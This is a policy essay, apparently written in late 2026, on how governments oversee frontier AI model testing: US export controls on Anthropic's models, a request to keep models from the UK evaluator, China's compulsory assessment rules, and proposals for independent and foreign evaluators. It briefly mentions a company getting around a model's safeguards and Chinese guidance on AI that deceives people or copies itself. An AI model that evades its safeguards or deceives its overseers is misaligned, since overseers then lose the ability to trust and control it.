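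On Friday, June 12, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, and Anthropic responded by taking them offline for everyone. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented.

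People involved gave Axios different explanations. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had communicated badly and failed to appreciate "the ideological differences". The White House pointed to the organisation with Chinese ties and said it had threatened to impose the controls a couple of weeks earlier. Sexton reported that another company had also found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. The controls lasted nearly three weeks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

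The administration was cautious with OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which it disliked. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, and according to Transformer, the government first delayed the model and then approved it. But OpenAI negotiated its delay, while Anthropic received a legal order. Without the test results for both models, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated the companies differently because one model was more dangerous.

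The evidence about how officials made the decision is more troubling than the evidence about their motives. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Even if the decision was right, an evaluator who saw a careful assessment go unused would have less reason to do the next one carefully.

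The officials also disagreed about priorities. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, while Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross and Bessent then clashed with each other. Evaluators in this position can't predict which official will prevail, so they don't know which kind of error to work hardest to avoid.

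### The request to keep models from Britain

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners.

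Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some US organisations. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

The official explanation makes sense for a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software. Each additional organisation with access adds a risk of leaks, and the United States would want time to repair its own systems. But AISI was probably the evaluator best placed to contradict an American assessment. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. A government would have made the same request whether it wanted to hide a bad result or was only worried about leaks.

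A delay for security reasons should have been short and ended once US agencies had finished, whereas a government trying to silence a critic would have kept finding reasons to extend it. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November 10, which fits that report. The quick reversal is some evidence against a lasting plan to exclude AISI, although it may also have followed British pressure. It also showed that the British tests depended on a decision in Washington.

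### China's compulsory assessment

China already requires a security assessment for many AI services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. This category is broad enough to include most public chatbots. The measures don't cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

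In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that explains what to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "core socialist values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image, but also promoting terrorism and producing obscene material.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
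- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services, such as medical ones.

The provider then has to meet these pass rates:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
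| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Many of the questions in that row concern China's political system, history and culture, so the service has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

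The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, and the national CAC makes the final decision. The Chinese rules call this "filing", but in practice it works much like approval, because officials can test the service themselves and withhold the filing number. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document in November 2025 and keeps its general approach.

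Political content features heavily in these tests. Providers must list at least 200 forbidden keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. The bank of test questions must have at least 50 on each risk in those two groups and 20 on each of the others. However, most of the 31 risks are not political, and many democracies also regulate privacy, discrimination and copyright.

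Catastrophic danger gets much less attention. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass rate for any of these.

The pass rates would be a poor test for catastrophic risks, because a service can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concerned one risk, and the provider sampled the bank proportionally, the service could fail every question on that risk and lose only 2.5 percentage points. Such a rule may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions on making a pathogen.

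### How China's rules differ from the US proposals

Evaluations under the Chinese rules mainly test what a public service says, while those under the American AI Security Act would test what a model could help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. A chatbot that is excellent at hacking but never criticises the Chinese government could therefore pass in China and fail in the United States. The opposite could happen to a harmless chatbot that discusses Chinese politics freely.

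The provider does the main assessment in China, whereas the NSA would do it under the American bill. The bill would also let the developer release its model if the NSA missed the deadline, and the Chinese measures contain no such rule.

China publishes its pass rates, including a requirement that a service refuse 95% of certain questions, while the NSA keeps its threshold secret. The Chinese tests include political criteria despite this openness, because the officials who published the criteria wanted them there. Publication lets people see what an overseer is testing for, but they also need some way to change it.

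China tests AI models mostly for threats to political stability, which is the wrong priority if the goal is to prevent catastrophes. Its government would answer that political stability is part of public safety. An American law could guard against a similar shift by listing the dangers that justify blocking a model and forbidding officials to consider political opinions in the model's output. Without such a list, a law that let an agency block "unsafe" models would allow a later administration to define "unsafe" to suit itself.

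### Separate roles and independent assessors

As a partial remedy for the NSA's double role, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. FFRDCs, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

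This would help most with honest mistakes, since another team would examine the NSA's methods. It would also protect assessors from developers better than the private arrangements in several of the bills. It would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and provide much of their funding. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract.

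Congress could reduce this pressure by funding the work separately for several years and requiring the centres to send their reports to congressional committees and the NSA at the same time. NIST could set the threshold, but its director also works for the president, so separating the two jobs would not protect either from the White House.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent, industry-led body instead, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. This would reduce the White House's influence over testing but give more to the companies whose models are tested.

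### Published criteria and fixed terms

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. The criteria might include whether an organisation runs an essential service, can keep a model secure and has the staff to fix weaknesses quickly. A rejected hospital group could then show that it met the criteria and ask for an explanation. Officials could still write criteria that favoured their friends, but they would have to publish them and apply them to everyone.

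A fixed term for CAISI's director might have made it harder to dismiss Burns after four days. But the president could still end the term at any time unless the law also limited the reasons for dismissal and the courts accepted that limit. A fixed term could also keep a bad director in office for years.

A weaker rule would require the president to send Congress written reasons before removing a director. It would have put an official reason on record, though it would not have saved Burns's job. The law could also limit how long an acting director may serve. That limit would have mattered more in 2026, because CAISI had no permanent head for most of the second half of the year.

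### Reports to Congress and appeals

Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to explain its policy on restricting models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted a framework set out in law and an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would suit regular reports, which could publish the number of reviews, flags and restrictions and put the results for each model in the classified annex.

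Legislators also have political interests, so a committee may look hard for mistakes under a president from the other party and ignore them under its own. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the administration can expect close attention, and Lau and colleagues list AI oversight among the investigations Democrats have promised. Evaluation has support in both parties, though. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's experts and called for more of their research in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), which he copied to the director of the NSA. An annual reporting requirement that applied whichever party was in power would be more reliable than letters from senators.

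A right to appeal would help developers when officials block their models unfairly. Anthropic might have used one in June to make the government show a judge its evidence about Mythos and Fable, in private if necessary. But appeals protect only against bias toward blocking models. If officials wrongly approve a dangerous model, its developer has no reason to complain, and the people it may harm don't yet know who they are. If only blocked developers can appeal, officials who dislike losing in court will tend to approve too many models. To balance this, the law could let evaluators send a written dissent to Congress when officials approve a model against their advice, and protect the jobs of those who do.

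### A second evaluator abroad

The American president can't dismiss the director of an evaluator in another country or stop its reports, a protection that the other safeguards don't offer. A foreign evaluator can also make the evidence strong enough to persuade a biased overseer. Suppose CAISI and AISI each flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, as in the worked example, and make their mistakes independently. A model that both flag has a 57% chance of being dangerous, compared with 14% if only one evaluator tests and flags it. A model that both pass has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

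The lenient overseer in the previous section released any model with less than a 25% chance of being dangerous, so a single flag did not stop a release. Flags from two tests would persuade this overseer to reject a model, and the value to the public would rise from $2 billion to $6.9 billion per model. The strict overseer approved only models with less than a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, and so rejected every model after one test. With a second test, the strict overseer would approve models that passed both, and the value would rise from zero to $7.6 billion per model. These figures leave out the cost of the second test and any delay.

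The gain would be smaller if the evaluators made the same mistakes, as they might if they shared their tests. They could agree on what to look for but choose their methods separately, and compare results only after both had finished.

AISI is better protected from the White House than CAISI is, but it is also subject to politics. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promoted it as part of a larger British role in AI regulation, so his government has a reason to protect its access to American companies. AISI can test only the models that developers give it, and this dependence may make it hesitate to publish a damaging result.

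Congress could make that access more secure by passing a law that lets developers share unreleased models with named evaluators in allied countries. Officials could still ask for a delay while they repaired American systems, but they would have to give a written reason and set an end date.
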